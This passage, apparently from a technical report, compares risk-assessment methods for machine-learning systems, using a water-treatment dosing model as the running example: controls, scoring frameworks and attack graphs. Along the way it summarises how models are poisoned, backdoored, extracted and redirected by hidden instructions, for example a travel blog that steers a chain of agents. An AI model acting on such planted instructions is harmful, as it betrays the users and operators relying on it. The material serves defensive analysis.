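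Standards offer limited help so far. CISA's guidance describes current international AI standards as broadly aligned with IT systems, and warns that AI may not meet the strict safety requirements of industrial plants. It points operators to three documents from the European standards body ETSI, which cover baseline security requirements, AI security guidance, and data supply chain security. In October 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition urged CISA to set mandatory rules for operational technology. According to Greig, the proposal is for equipment owned by federal agencies, so it would leave out a city's water works.

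### Language models that move robots

General-purpose language models now control robots in tests, such as the vehicle that obeyed printed signs in the experiments by Burbano and colleagues. This adds a step in which the model writes an instruction and a motion tool turns it into motor commands. The entry for a forged tool request can cover the instruction, and the older equipment entries can cover the loss of control. The expert has to connect these entries and add a person who shares the robot's space.

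According to CISA's guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. A separate safety limit is harder to design for a robot than for a chlorine pump. The pump's output is a single number, so a minimum and a maximum may be enough. A robot arm can move at a safe speed and still hit someone, so its limit must also account for where people are. If the limit relies on the same camera as the language model, one misleading scene could cause both to fail.

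## Controls for machine-learning components and how to encode them

In Spyderisk, a control reduces a risk only as part of a control strategy, which the expert attaches to a particular threat. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a web server's certificate, which proves the server's identity but stops an impostor only if the visitor's browser checks it. The strategy therefore needs a control at the server and another at the browser to have any effect.

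Many machine-learning controls also have two parts that must both be in place. For example, a supplier's signature on a parameter file protects the water works only if the endpoint rejects unsigned files. The table lists the main strategies for the plant, roughly in the order that data passes through it.

| Strategy | Assets that hold the controls | Threat it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source of the data and reject implausible records | Training data, validation program | Faulty or poisoned training data |
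| Sign files and check the signatures | Training data, model parameters, and the programs that load them | Replaced files |
| Test each new model before release | Testing data, the program that approves models | Bad parameters reach the endpoint |
| Use robust training | Training algorithm | Poisoning, manipulated inputs |
| Add privacy noise during training | Training algorithm | Leaks of training records |
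| Limit queries and the detail of answers | Inference endpoint | Model extraction, leaks of training records |
| Monitor inputs and predictions | Performance monitor | Drift, manipulated inputs |
| Fall back to a fixed dose or manual dosing | Pump controller, operator | Harm from a wrong prediction |
| Require a person's approval | Operator, the tool that carries out the action | Harmful set-points and tool requests |

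### What each control can stop

Range checks on training data catch obvious accidental errors. They may also catch some poisoning through the statistical traces that Obioma and colleagues identified, but these traces can be hard to notice in a small number of records.

A record of where the data came from helps even if no check detects the poisoned data. If the utility learns that someone tampered with the outlet sensor on a certain day, it can delete that day's 1,440 records and retrain on the other 128,160. Retraining shortens the harm but doesn't make the attack less likely, so Spyderisk has nowhere to record the benefit.

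A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it stops matching if anyone alters the file. It is a strong control against an intruder who replaces the parameter file, but it does not protect against poisoned records, because the training server trains the model on them and then signs the bad model. The expert should attach this strategy to the threat of a replaced file, but not to threats that carry errors from training data into parameters.

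Testing before release can catch a model that is bad in general, but it should not count as a control against backdoors unless the test includes the trigger. Comparing each model with the previous day's also misses the intruder described earlier, who lowers the recorded doses by 1% a day. Comparing it with a fixed reference model, with a tolerance of 10%, would raise an alarm on the 11th night, when the doses were 10.5% too low. But the right dose may change by more than 10% between seasons, so engineers would have to update the reference model and might replace it with a poisoned one.

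Robust training limits the influence of any small group of records. In the three-record example, one altered dose pulled the parameter w from 1 down to 0.68. Suppose the algorithm instead divides each dose by its reading and takes the median as w. The ratios are 1, 1 and 0.5, so w stays at 1. If the intruder also halves the second dose, the ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and w drops to 0.5. This method fully protects w until the intruder controls more than half of the records.

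Choosing a simpler model can have a similar effect, as it did for the attack detectors that Ozbek and colleagues tested.

Engineers can also train a model on manipulated inputs so that it learns to handle them. This mainly helps against manipulations like those used in training, so small pixel changes and printed patches need separate strategies.

The value of a query limit depends on how many queries an attacker needs. At 20 queries a day, collecting 1,000 answers through one account would take 50 days. But an attacker can copy the three-parameter dosing formula with three queries, so no practical limit protects it. Checks on new accounts are as important as the limit, because one attacker may hold thousands of accounts.

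Monitoring is most effective against attackers who don't know how it works. In tests by Erba and colleagues, simple replays of old readings usually set off alarms, but attacks that followed the links between sensors did not.

Fallback modes and human approval act after the model has made its prediction, so they can limit harm from poisoning, manipulated inputs and ordinary faults. Parts of a system that nobody designed as a defence, such as the memory for road signs in commercial cars, can also limit harm.

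Approval works better for rare actions, such as a maintenance assistant's request to change an alarm limit, than for a new dose every minute. Manual dosing is useful only while the utility can staff it.

### Setting the ceilings

Phillips and colleagues rate most control strategies "Safe", which limits the threat's likelihood to Negligible at most. This rating is reasonable for encryption, because repeated failed attempts to decrypt a file bring an attacker no closer to reading it. The practical way around encryption is to steal the key, which the expert can model as a separate threat.

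A filter for poisoned data is different, because an attacker can keep changing the poison until some gets through. If each attempt has a chance p of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A filter that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of letting at least one of 100 attempts through. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better, and one with a copy of the filter can practise without sending anything to the plant. MITRE lists both training proxy models and crafting adversarial data as ways attackers prepare.

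A ceiling is also a poor way to describe a filter that stops a fixed share of attacks. On Spyderisk's scale, a filter that stops nine attacks in ten should lower any likelihood by one level. A ceiling of Low gives a different result:

| Likelihood without the filter | Likelihood if nine in ten attacks fail | Likelihood with a ceiling of Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | Low |
| Medium | Low | Low |
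| Low | Very low | Low |

The ceiling overstates the filter's benefit when attacks are frequent and doesn't reflect it when they are rare. The expert can partly correct for this by estimating how many attacks will succeed. If a plant faces ten attempts a year and the filter stops nine in ten, about one a year succeeds and the ceiling should be Medium. If the filter stops 99 in 100, one succeeds every ten years and the ceiling can be Low.

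Usually nobody knows the number of attempts or the success rate. The expert could then base the rating on the quality of the evidence, provided that the control did well in the tests:

| Evidence for the control | Effectiveness | Ceiling on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical guarantee, with the ways around it modelled as separate threats | Safe | Negligible |
| Tests with realistic accidents, for accidental threats only | Very high | Very low |
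| Tests by attackers who knew the defence and adapted to it | High | Low |
| Tests against fixed, published attacks only | Medium | Medium |
| No tests on a similar model | No credit | Unchanged |

These values are starting points, not measurements. The middle rows matter most, because a defence that stops every published attack may still fail against one designed specifically for it.

Each rating applies to a strategy rather than to a control, so one control can have several ratings. The program that screens training records could be rated Very high against mixed-up units and Medium against deliberate poisoning. Query limits need two ratings against the extraction threat, one for an attacker with a single account and a weaker one for an attacker with thousands.

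Spyderisk also doesn't combine the effects of partial controls. Two independent filters that each let through 10% of attacks would together let through 1%, but if each has a ceiling of Low, the likelihood stays at Low. The expert can write another strategy that requires both filters and give it a higher rating. This is justified only if the filters are independent, and two checks that read the same corrupted outlet sensor would probably fail together.

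### Controls that create threats

Some controls create new threats. For example, using a password creates the threat of password guessing. Spyderisk records this with an "enable" link from the control strategy to the new threat.

Several machine-learning controls need such a link:

| Strategy | Threat it limits | Threat it enables |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly retraining | Drift | Poisoning through new records |
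| Explanations on the operator's screen | The operator accepts a wrong dose | Extraction from the explanations |
| Privacy noise in training | Leaks of training records | Wrong doses caused by the noise |
| Signature checks | Replaced parameters | The endpoint refuses a good model after a key expires |
| One query limit shared by all users | Extraction | An attacker uses up everyone's queries |
| Robust training | Poisoning | The model ignores rare but real conditions, such as floods |

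Nightly retraining is the most important case at the water works. Suppose that without it the model would drift and give wrong doses about once a year, and that retraining is rated Very high against drift. An intruder has a Low likelihood of altering new records. Those records would not affect a model that was never updated after its initial training.

| | No retraining | Retraining without the "enable" link | Retraining with the "enable" link |
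|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses from drift | Medium | Very low | Very low |
| Wrong doses from new poisoned records | Negligible | Negligible | Low |
| Overall likelihood | Medium | Very low | Low |
| Risk if the impact is High | High | Low | Medium |

Retraining is still worthwhile here, but Spyderisk would overstate its benefit if the expert left out the link. The table also shows that retraining more often would not lower the risk further, because the remaining risk comes from poisoning. The link is either present or absent, so quarterly retraining would enable the same threat as nightly retraining, even though engineers would have three months to inspect the data. The expert could instead write a separate strategy for each schedule, each enabling its own version of the threat.

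An explanation that helps the operator can also reveal the dosing model's parameters. The expert can reduce this conflict by placing the explanation control at the operator's screen rather than at the endpoint. Only someone who can see the screen could then carry out the threat that the control enables, which would rule out an outside consultant who can only send queries.

Differential privacy adds random noise so that no single record noticeably affects what can be learned from a model. The loss of accuracy depends on the amount of data. In the three-child hospital example, w was 0.68 because the third child had received half the expected dose; with the full dose, it would have been 1. To hide which dose the child received, the noise has to be at least comparable to the difference, 0.32. The dose for a 30-kilogram child is 3w, so an error of 0.32 in w changes the dose by almost 1 when the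 expected dose is 3.

With 1,000 copies of each record, halving one child's dose changes w by only 0.00032. Noise of that size changes the dose by about 0.001, which hardly matters. A large hospital could therefore have both privacy and accuracy, but a small clinic might have to choose between them. The expert should make the enabled threat depend on how reliable the model is when tested with the noise.

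### Scoring controls from a project's files

An analyst using Spyderisk marks a control as present or absent. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, propose a more detailed method, in which an assessor inspects a project's files and scores each control from 0 to 3. They define 62 controls, each with its own scoring rules. Four of them would be useful at the water works:

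| Control | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query limit | None | Fixed | Separate for each customer | Adapts to use |
| Screening for poisoned data | None | Occasional | Automated | Continuous, and can block data |
| Model provenance | Untracked | Stated | Documented | Cryptographically signed |
| Drift monitoring | None | Basic performance measures | Drift alarms | Drift alarms that trigger retraining |

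The framework connects these scores to the mitigations that MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists for each attack technique. Huang and colleagues decide which controls each mitigation requires and which are alternatives to one another. A mitigation's strength is the lower of its weakest mandatory control's score and its best alternative's score.

They also divide the mitigations for each technique into core ones, which block the main way the attack works, and optional ones, which provide extra protection. Four rules then give the technique a feasibility level, from 0 (hardest for the attacker) to 3 (easiest). If k is the strength of the weakest core mitigation and o that of the weakest optional one, the rules amount to:

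feasibility = the larger of (3 − k) and (2 − o)

Suppose access control and query limits are core mitigations against extraction, and monitoring is optional. The water works scores 2 for access control, 1 for its query limit and 0 for monitoring. Then k = 1 and o = 0, so feasibility is 2. Raising the query-limit score to 3 leaves feasibility at 2, because there is still no monitoring. If the monitoring score also rises to 2, feasibility falls to 1.

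The framework doesn't estimate how often anyone will attempt an attack, so feasibility is not a likelihood. The system's owner sets the impact separately, also from 0 to 3.

Huang and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples among all the permitted scores, to verify four properties:

- Mitigation strengths and feasibility levels always stay between 0 and 3.
- Every set of scores produces a feasibility level.
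- The result is always the most severe level whose rule applies.
- Improving a control never makes an attack more feasible.

The solver found no counterexample in 302 searches. This is useful assurance that the program follows its rules, but it cannot show that the rules describe real attacks correctly.

The last property also prevents the framework from representing side effects. Adding a control can make an attack possible, which is why Spyderisk has an "enable" link. The framework's highest score for drift monitoring requires automatic retraining. This gives an attacker a way to introduce poisoned data, but the framework can never count it against a project.

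### The hardening test

Huang and colleagues applied the framework to specific versions of five open-source projects. KServe and TorchServe serve models, vLLM runs language models, Ultralytics provides image-recognition models, and Cassava Example is a small demonstration that deploys a cassava-leaf classifier. Public files can provide evidence for only some controls, so the test used 15 of the 62 and covered 54 attack techniques. A control without visible evidence scored 0.

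They then raised up to eight controls in each project to 3 and ran the calculation again. These controls included fixed software versions, vulnerability scanning, a bill of materials, file hashes, incident response and performance monitoring. The summary index is the sum of feasibility times impact over all techniques, with impact set to 2 throughout. The highest possible index is 54 × 3 × 2 = 324.

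| Project | Index before | Index after | Techniques at level 3 before | Techniques at level 3 after | Techniques at level 0 before | Techniques at level 0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | 198 | 184 | 19 | 19 | 2 | 9 |
| vLLM | 232 | 210 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 9 |
| Ultralytics | 298 | 256 | 42 | 38 | 0 | 9 |
| TorchServe | 268 | 230 | 30 | 25 | 0 | 9 |
| Cassava Example | 324 | 266 | 54 | 43 | 0 | 9 |

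The worst-case risk stayed at 6, the maximum, in every project. The changes did not include access control, query limits or detection of abusive queries, so techniques that depend on those controls remained at level 3. This result is sensible because better software hygiene does not make up for a missing core control.

But the test does not show that the controls work, because the researchers changed the scores in the calculation without attacking any of the projects. They had also verified beforehand that higher scores never increase feasibility, so the index could not have risen. In a stronger test, researchers would attempt extraction or poisoning before and after the changes and check whether fewer attacks succeed at lower feasibility levels.

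In a second test, Huang and colleagues made real changes to software, adding automatic bills of materials and code scanning to copies of KServe and vLLM. In each copy, one technique moved from level 1 to level 0, which lowers the index by 2. This shows that the framework responds to new evidence in a project's files, but again nobody attacked the software.

The comparison between projects also has a problem. Ultralytics scores at least as well as TorchServe on each of the ten controls that apply to both, yet its index is higher (298 against 268). The framework apparently treats the five controls that don't apply to Ultralytics as missing. A knowledge base should instead use the matching pattern to leave out threats that cannot occur, such as extraction through an endpoint that doesn't exist.

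The scores also depend on who assigns them. Two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases and differed by more than one level in only one. Huang and colleagues argue that one-level differences are unlikely to dominate the results. However, the difference between 0 and 1 can decide whether a technique gets the highest feasibility level. In six cases, including KServe's query limit, one assessor gave a 0 and the other a 1.

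The choice of mandatory controls has an even larger effect. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, the index stayed at 324 for all five projects after the changes, because one missing control cancelled the improvements in the others. When they treated all controls as alternatives, the index fell by 10% to 23%.

Adding the scoring rules to Spyderisk would still help analysts decide whether a control is good enough to mark as present, and they could link to the file that supports the decision. The rules should not set the ceiling, because a screen for poisoned data can score 3 for running continuously and blocking data even if it misses most of the poisoned data.

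### Official control lists

Official lists usually describe what an organisation should achieve, while a knowledge base needs controls at particular assets. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026), a model of secure software development, can help connect the two. It separates an objective, the practice that achieves it, the mechanism that implements the practice, and the evidence that the mechanism is in place. For model extraction, the objective might be that no user can collect enough answers to copy the model. The mechanism is a query limit at the endpoint, and the evidence is the endpoint's log. Spyderisk's controls mostly correspond to mechanisms.

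Farinha checked the model against 31 sources, ten of them about AI, and did not need to add a domain. But the model leaves out physical security and staff training, so it would not cover a locked kiosk or an operator's skill at manual dosing.

The most relevant official list is a set of control overlays from NIST. Each overlay selects controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to a particular use. NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January. One of its two examples is predictive maintenance, in which a model uses sensor data to predict equipment failures and create work orders. Engineers later update the model based on what maintenance was actually needed. This example is similar to the water works, but a work order has a less immediate effect than a chlorine dose.

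The outline describes 11 controls in detail and lists 48 more candidates. Seven of them could map to Spyderisk like this:

| NIST control | Possible control in Spyderisk | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Separate, restricted accounts for the training algorithm, endpoint and monitor | Poisoning, replaced parameters |
| SR-04, provenance | Source records for the training data and parameters | Poisoned or replaced files |
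| SA-15(01), quality metrics | A release test at the program that approves models | Bad parameters reach the endpoint |
| SC-07(10), prevent exfiltration | Query and output limits at the endpoint | Extraction, leaks of training records |
| SI-19(06), differential privacy | Noise at the training algorithm | Leaks of training records |
| SI-04(02), real-time monitoring | Alerts at the performance monitor | Poisoning, manipulated inputs, extraction |
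| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | A fixed backup dose at the pump controller | Harm from a wrong prediction |

Each detailed entry in the outline lists the control, the stages of the model's life when it applies, any assumptions, and the related attacks. The stages help the expert find the right assets and the attacks help identify the threats, while the assumptions may point to other controls that the strategy needs. The expert still has to supply the ceiling, any side effects, and the arrangement of assets that makes the threat possible.

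The outline also assumes that the organisation already has NIST's standard controls for a moderate-impact system, so an analyst should not mark those controls as present just because a plant has adopted the overlay. Six of the 11 detailed controls go beyond that standard set. A water works where a wrong dose could make people ill may need to start from the high-impact set.

None of the overlays is final. NIST aimed to publish the first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved this to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, and planned to finish the series in 2027. The series will cover predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and agents. At the start of December 2026, the January outline was still the newest document on NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project had "AI Systems"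 in its name until October, when NIST changed it to follow an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage.

The attack codes in the outline, which come from the taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), may change as well. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which is open for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents and adds a separate index of attacks on them. An expert who adds these codes to a knowledge base now should record the edition with each one, so that a later change doesn't attach a control to the wrong threat.

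## Estimating likelihood and severity with attack graphs

Spyderisk rates the likelihood of an attack on a scale of six ordered levels. An attack graph can instead have a number at each step, so an analyst can multiply the numbers along each route and compare routes. To do this for machine learning, Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL and asked experts to score the severity of different attacks. Their graph is more reliable than their numbers, because small changes can alter how the numbers rank.

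### How MulVAL builds a graph

MulVAL's input consists of facts and rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. A fact describes the plant, such as which computer stores the training data. A rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all be true. A simplified rule for the water works might look like this:

`canChange(Person, File) :- canLogIn(Person, Computer), storedOn(File, Computer).`

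The symbol ":-" means "if". The capitalised words are variables, so the rule applies to any person, file and computer. The analyst names the attacker's goal, and MulVAL traces every way to derive it from the facts. The resulting graph has three types of node:

| Node | What it represents | Inputs it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Given fact | Something an analyst or scanner has entered | None |
| Attack step | One use of a rule | All of them |
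| Derived fact | Something the attacker could achieve | Any one of them |

*Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (Stan, Bitton and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a database server that anyone on the internet can reach and whose software has a known flaw. The graph has four given facts and two attack steps. The first step gives the attacker network access to the server, and the second lets them run programs on it. If the attacker could also log in with a stolen password, the final node would have a second input, and either input would be enough to reach it.

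MulVAL derives each result once and stores it, which keeps the analysis of large networks manageable. An earlier tool that used a different method took two hours to build an attack graph for five computers and eight exploits.

Stan and colleagues also added facts about industrial networks, such as which devices share a cable and which issue commands to the others. A water utility would need these facts to trace an attack from an office computer to a pump.

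### Rules for attacks on a model

The first rule in the table is an ordinary MulVAL rule. Bitton and colleagues added the others.

| What the attacker gains | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The ability to run programs on a server | The server runs a network service; the service has a flaw that lets a remote attacker gain privileges; the attacker can reach it over the network |
| Access to a model | The person is malicious; a known computer stores the model file; the person can read that file |
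| The ability to query a model | The person is malicious; a prediction service offers the model; the person can reach the service; its access rules allow the connection |
| A wrong prediction, through yes-or-no queries | The person is malicious and can query the model; the model has an evasion vulnerability; the person knows the model's task |
| A wrong prediction, through poisoning | Ten conditions, described below |

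Five of the conditions for poisoning concern preparation. There must be an attacker and a target model, and attacks prepared on a similar model must also work on the target. The attacker must know the model's task and have data similar to the real training data. Four more conditions allow the attacker to insert the poison: the model is vulnerable to poisoning, the attacker can write to some training records and some labels, and the plant keeps retraining the model. Finally, the attacker needs limited query access to submit the input that the poison was designed for.

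Like Spyderisk's "enable" link from the retraining control, the retraining condition removes this threat at a plant that never updates its model.

Other conditions don't fit the water works. The river supplies the dosing model's inputs, so a poisoner doesn't need to submit any. An attacker who makes the outlet sensor read too high changes only the labels, but the rule also requires write access to the training records. Unless the expert wrote separate rules for these attacks, the graph would omit them.

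### Severity scores from eight experts

The severity score combines the access and knowledge an attack requires, its impact, its performance (how well it works), and the complexity of the pipeline it has to get through. Greater requirements lower the score, while greater impact and performance raise it.

To set the weights, eight experts in security and machine learning compared these factors in pairs. For example, they judged whether an attacker would find it harder to obtain data similar to the training data or to manipulate what a sensor measures, and how much harder.

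Suppose an expert considers reading the model file twice as hard as writing to the training data, and writing to the training data three times as hard as querying the endpoint. Reading the file should then be six times as hard as querying, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An expert who instead rated reading the file only twice as hard as querying would fail the method's consistency check. Bitton and colleagues asked experts to revise answers that failed.

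The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers consider strong. The experts therefore held similar views, but those views could still be wrong.

| Attack | Severity score |
|---|---|
| Model extraction through queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion using only the model's decisions | 7.9 |
| Membership inference through queries | 7.7 |
| Theft of the model file | 7.0 |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | 6.9 |
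| Poisoning, depending on the type | 5.6 to 6.8 |

Extraction and evasion through queries ranked high because they require little from the attacker. Poisoning ranked low despite its impact because the experts thought write access to the training data was hard to obtain. They also thought testing a new model on a small share of live data made attacks much more difficult.

This ranking is a judgement from 2021. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 support the high score for extraction, at least for commercial language models. The low score for poisoning is now harder to justify. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to contribute to a model trained on public text, and later experiments found that a few hundred documents can be enough to implant a simple backdoor.

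*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) lists a related attack on a language model that searches a store of documents. The attack needed only one planted file and succeeded 64% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It involves no training, so it is closer to prompt injection, but it also depends on write access that may be easy to get.

The experts' assumption may still be reasonable for a waterworks that trains only on its own sensor data. A single score for poisoning can't reflect this difference between systems, but the graph can because it determines from the system's layout whether an outsider can write to the training data.

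### Two routes to a wrong prediction

Bitton and colleagues demonstrate their method on a fictional company network. It has a public web server, a prediction service for customers, an internal feature store, and a training server that releases a new model every hour. MulVAL found two attack paths that lead to a wrong prediction.

On the direct route, the attacker poses as a customer and uses the model's outputs to find an input that produces a wrong output. On the other route, the attacker takes over the web server, which is allowed to connect to the feature store, and then uses SQL injection to alter the training data there.

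The risk of a route is its likelihood times its impact. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

| | Direct evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the web server | Not needed | 0.71 |
| SQL injection | Not needed | 0.61 |
| Attack on the model | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Likelihood of the whole route | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Impact | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Risk | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The company should therefore deal with direct evasion first. Poisoning has twice the impact, but the attacker must complete two ordinary break-ins before starting it.

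Equation 3, as printed, contradicts this example. It gives high-performance attacks a probability of 0.35 and low-performance attacks 0.71, whereas the example gives the low-performance poisoning attack 0.35. Under the equation, the poisoning route would have a risk of 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.71 × 0.66, or about 0.203. It would then rank above direct evasion, which would stay at 0.201, instead of below it.

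The values were probably carried over from the formula for ordinary software flaws, where "high" refers to how complicated an attack is. The example's version makes more sense, because an attack that performs well should be more likely to succeed. Bitton and colleagues published a journal version in *ACM Computing Surveys* in September 2023, and anyone implementing the method should check the equation there first.

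The impact values are also very simple, with each of the three security goals (integrity, availability and confidentiality) counting for a third. Direct evasion affects one goal and poisoning affects two. The experts had given the goals different weights, equivalent to 39%, 14% and 47% of the total. With those weights, the risks would be 0.24 for direct evasion and 0.08 for poisoning, so the order would stay the same.

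Neither set of weights depends on what the model controls, so a wrong chlorine dose counts the same as a wrong label on a photo. The poisoning route would rank first if its impact were more than about four times that of direct evasion (0.61 divided by 0.15). This is quite possible at the water works, since a poisoned model may cause bad doses for weeks, while one manipulated reading may cause a bad dose for a minute.

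### Borrowed probabilities and linked steps

The values 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 come from version 2 of the flaw-scoring system CVSS, which uses them as weights for how complicated a flaw is to exploit when calculating its severity score. They are not measured success rates and don't refer to any period of time, so a probability of 0.61 could apply to one attempt, one year or the lifetime of the plant.

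The range is also narrow, since the easiest flaw is only about twice as likely to be exploited as the hardest. The probability of exploiting three easy flaws in a row is 0.71³, or 0.36, almost the same as for one hard flaw. In practice, an attacker with a ready-made tool for each easy flaw might exploit all three in an afternoon and never succeed with the hard one.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, but an attacker skilled enough to take over the web server is probably good at SQL injection too. In the extreme case where success at the hardest step guarantees success at the others, the poisoning route has a likelihood of 0.35 instead of 0.15. Its risk is then 0.23, which is higher than the risk of direct evasion.

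Where any one of several inputs is enough, the method combines two probabilities p and q as p + q − pq. This can overstate the likelihood. Suppose two routes start at the same web server and each continues through a different flaw with a probability of 0.61. Each route has a likelihood of 0.43, and the formula combines them to give 0.68. But both routes fail if the attacker can't get into the web server, so the correct figure is 0.60.

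The calculation processes a node only after processing all its inputs, so it can't finish if the graph contains a loop. The water works' graph has a loop from doses to training data and back, which an expert would have to cut first.

### Numbers or ordered levels

Spyderisk can follow the loop by making repeated passes, and its rule of taking the least likely cause gives the same result as the extreme case above. Its likelihood levels are about a factor of ten apart, so 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 would probably all fall within one level. The two routes would then be rated equally likely, and their ranking would depend on the impact levels the analyst assigned.

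This loses some information, because a route with three obstacles is usually harder than a route with one, but it avoids implying that the estimates are precise enough to distinguish 0.20 from 0.10.

Huang and colleagues criticise the MulVAL extension for relying on subjective weights, which another organisation may not reproduce. Their own framework avoids probabilities but also depends on human choices.

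| Decision | MulVAL with the new rules | Spyderisk |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker reach the model at all? | Yes, if the rules cover the route | Yes, if the threats cover the route |
| Which routes would a new firewall rule block? | Yes, by changing the facts and running it again | Yes, by adding the control and running it again |
| Which of two routes should the utility deal with first? | Only if the order survives reasonable changes to the numbers | Only if the risk levels differ |
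| Could the attack make customers ill? | Only with extra rules for the equipment and the water | Yes, if the model includes the equipment and the people |
| How much is a control worth in money? | No | No |

The graph is most useful for the second decision. If the company in the demonstration stopped the web server from connecting to the feature store, the poisoning route would disappear, whatever the probabilities. Given those probabilities, the overall likelihood of a wrong prediction would fall only from 0.67 to 0.61, because direct evasion would remain. Blocking direct evasion instead would reduce it to 0.15.

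A decision about money would need estimates of how often attacks happen and what they cost, for example from a Monte Carlo simulation.

### Scoring AI flaws since 2024

Analysts could avoid special scores for machine learning if CVSS worked well for AI. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other general scoring schemes to 56 attacks on language models. The scores varied very little between types of attack, so they would be of limited use for setting priorities. However, three language models produced the ratings, and the way they rate attacks may explain some of the uniformity.

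The choice of scheme also affects the ratings. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) compares CVSS 3.1 with the risk rating method from OWASP, a non-profit security foundation. OWASP's method usually produced the higher level. It rated six threats as critical, while CVSS rated none that high.

CVSS can also give low scores to attacks that worry AI specialists. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examines skills, add-on packages of instructions for AI agents. On CVSS 4.0's ten-point scale, command injection averaged 4.16, supply-chain problems 2.30 and data exposure 1.84. A language model acting as a judge still marked the last two as suspicious, because their harm came from what the instructions would make an agent do later.

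Using a language model to assign the scores introduces further errors. In an example from *Narratives Mislead* (2026), a model scored a bug report 6.1 after inferring that the flaw led to an account takeover, which the reporter had never claimed. When the researchers made the model separate the reporter's claims from the observed effect, the score fell to 4.2. In another example, interpreting a single CVSS metric differently changed the score by up to 1.4 points.

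Several groups have proposed replacements. *CORTEX* (2025) presents a composite risk score for AI systems and criticises CVSS for having no adjustments for AI. The best known is probably OWASP's AIVSS. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current version to 19 March 2026. According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS starts with the CVSS 4.0 score of a published flaw, then takes into account the agent's own risk, the level of threat and protective measures.

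The agent's risk depends on ten factors that can amplify harm. OWASP cautions that the ratings are ordinal, so their order is meaningful but the distances between them are not. Going from no autonomy to a little may matter much more than going from a little to a lot, but adding the ratings treats both steps the same. AIVSS also fits a home-made dosing model poorly, because there is no published flaw to start from.

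### Success rates from published attacks

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), which shares an author with the MulVAL extension, replaces the borrowed CVSS values with success rates from research papers. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire about one particular attacker, giving answers between 0 and 1. For each type of attack, the software multiplies the relevant answers, rescales the result, and multiplies it by the success rate of similar published attacks. It calculates the likelihoods of digital and physical attacks separately, then combines them. For example, likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. It then multiplies the combined likelihood by the impact to get a score out of 10.

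One of the six systems they tested ranks customer reviews for an online shop. The attacker can post reviews and see where they appear.

| Attack on the review system | Score |
|---|---|
| Evasion by repeated attempts | 5.984 |
| Evasion prepared on a similar model | 5.593 |
| Slowing the system, using its response times | 2.849 |
| Slowing the system, using a similar model | 2.737 |
| Model extraction | 2.682 |

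Evasion by repeated attempts was among the top threats in nearly every system, as the 2021 experts would have expected. Model extraction ranked much lower here than it did in their ranking, mainly because a copy of the review model would do the shop little harm.

Success rates are a better starting point than CVSS weights, but most of them come from laboratories. More than half of the publications in the dataset are about computer vision, so a dosing model would have few close matches, and the software would have to use less similar attacks. A language model extracted the data, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8.

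The method's impact formula contains an error. As printed, it multiplies terms of the form (1 − severity), so an attack with maximum severity would have no impact. The accompanying explanation describes the opposite, so the intended formula is presumably one minus that product.

The adjustment for defences is a bigger problem. If robust training reduces an attack's success rate to 30%, the adjustment multiplies the attack's score by 0.3, reducing a score of 6.0 to 1.8. But the original score already includes the success rate before training. If that rate was 40%, the score should fall by only a quarter, to 4.5.

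Shapira and colleagues asked the people who worked on each system whether they agreed with the top threats, and three outside experts rated the overall accuracy at 9 out of 10. Both groups saw the software's ranking before giving their opinions, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

### Attack graphs for agents and supply chains

Gandhi and colleagues extended MulVAL to applications with several AI agents. Their facts describe which agents exchange messages, which tools each agent has, and which known attacks work on the agents' language models. The supporting database has 44 records covering 37 model versions, with success rates where the original papers report them.

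In one demonstration, three agents plan a trip. The first agent receives a request to prefer a certain travel blog. The second agent reads the blog, which contains hidden instructions, and the third sends the traveller to a place the attacker chose. MulVAL reproduced all three steps.

The researchers designed both the attack and the rules, however, so this result was expected. The rule for the second step applies only if someone has already manipulated the first agent. If the second agent found the same blog through an ordinary search, the graph would show no attack. The maintenance assistant at the water works would need a rule that starts with a hostile document.

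Their risk score for an agent also uses its number of connections as a stand-in for impact. An agent connected only to the chlorine pump would therefore seem less important than one that exchanges messages with five others.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) takes a similar approach to a language model that gives clinical advice. It breaks the attacker's goal into five branches, including prompt injection and tampering with the model, and scores them with CVSS 3.1. It uses published flaws as stand-ins for the system's own weaknesses, so the scores depend partly on which flaws the researchers picked.

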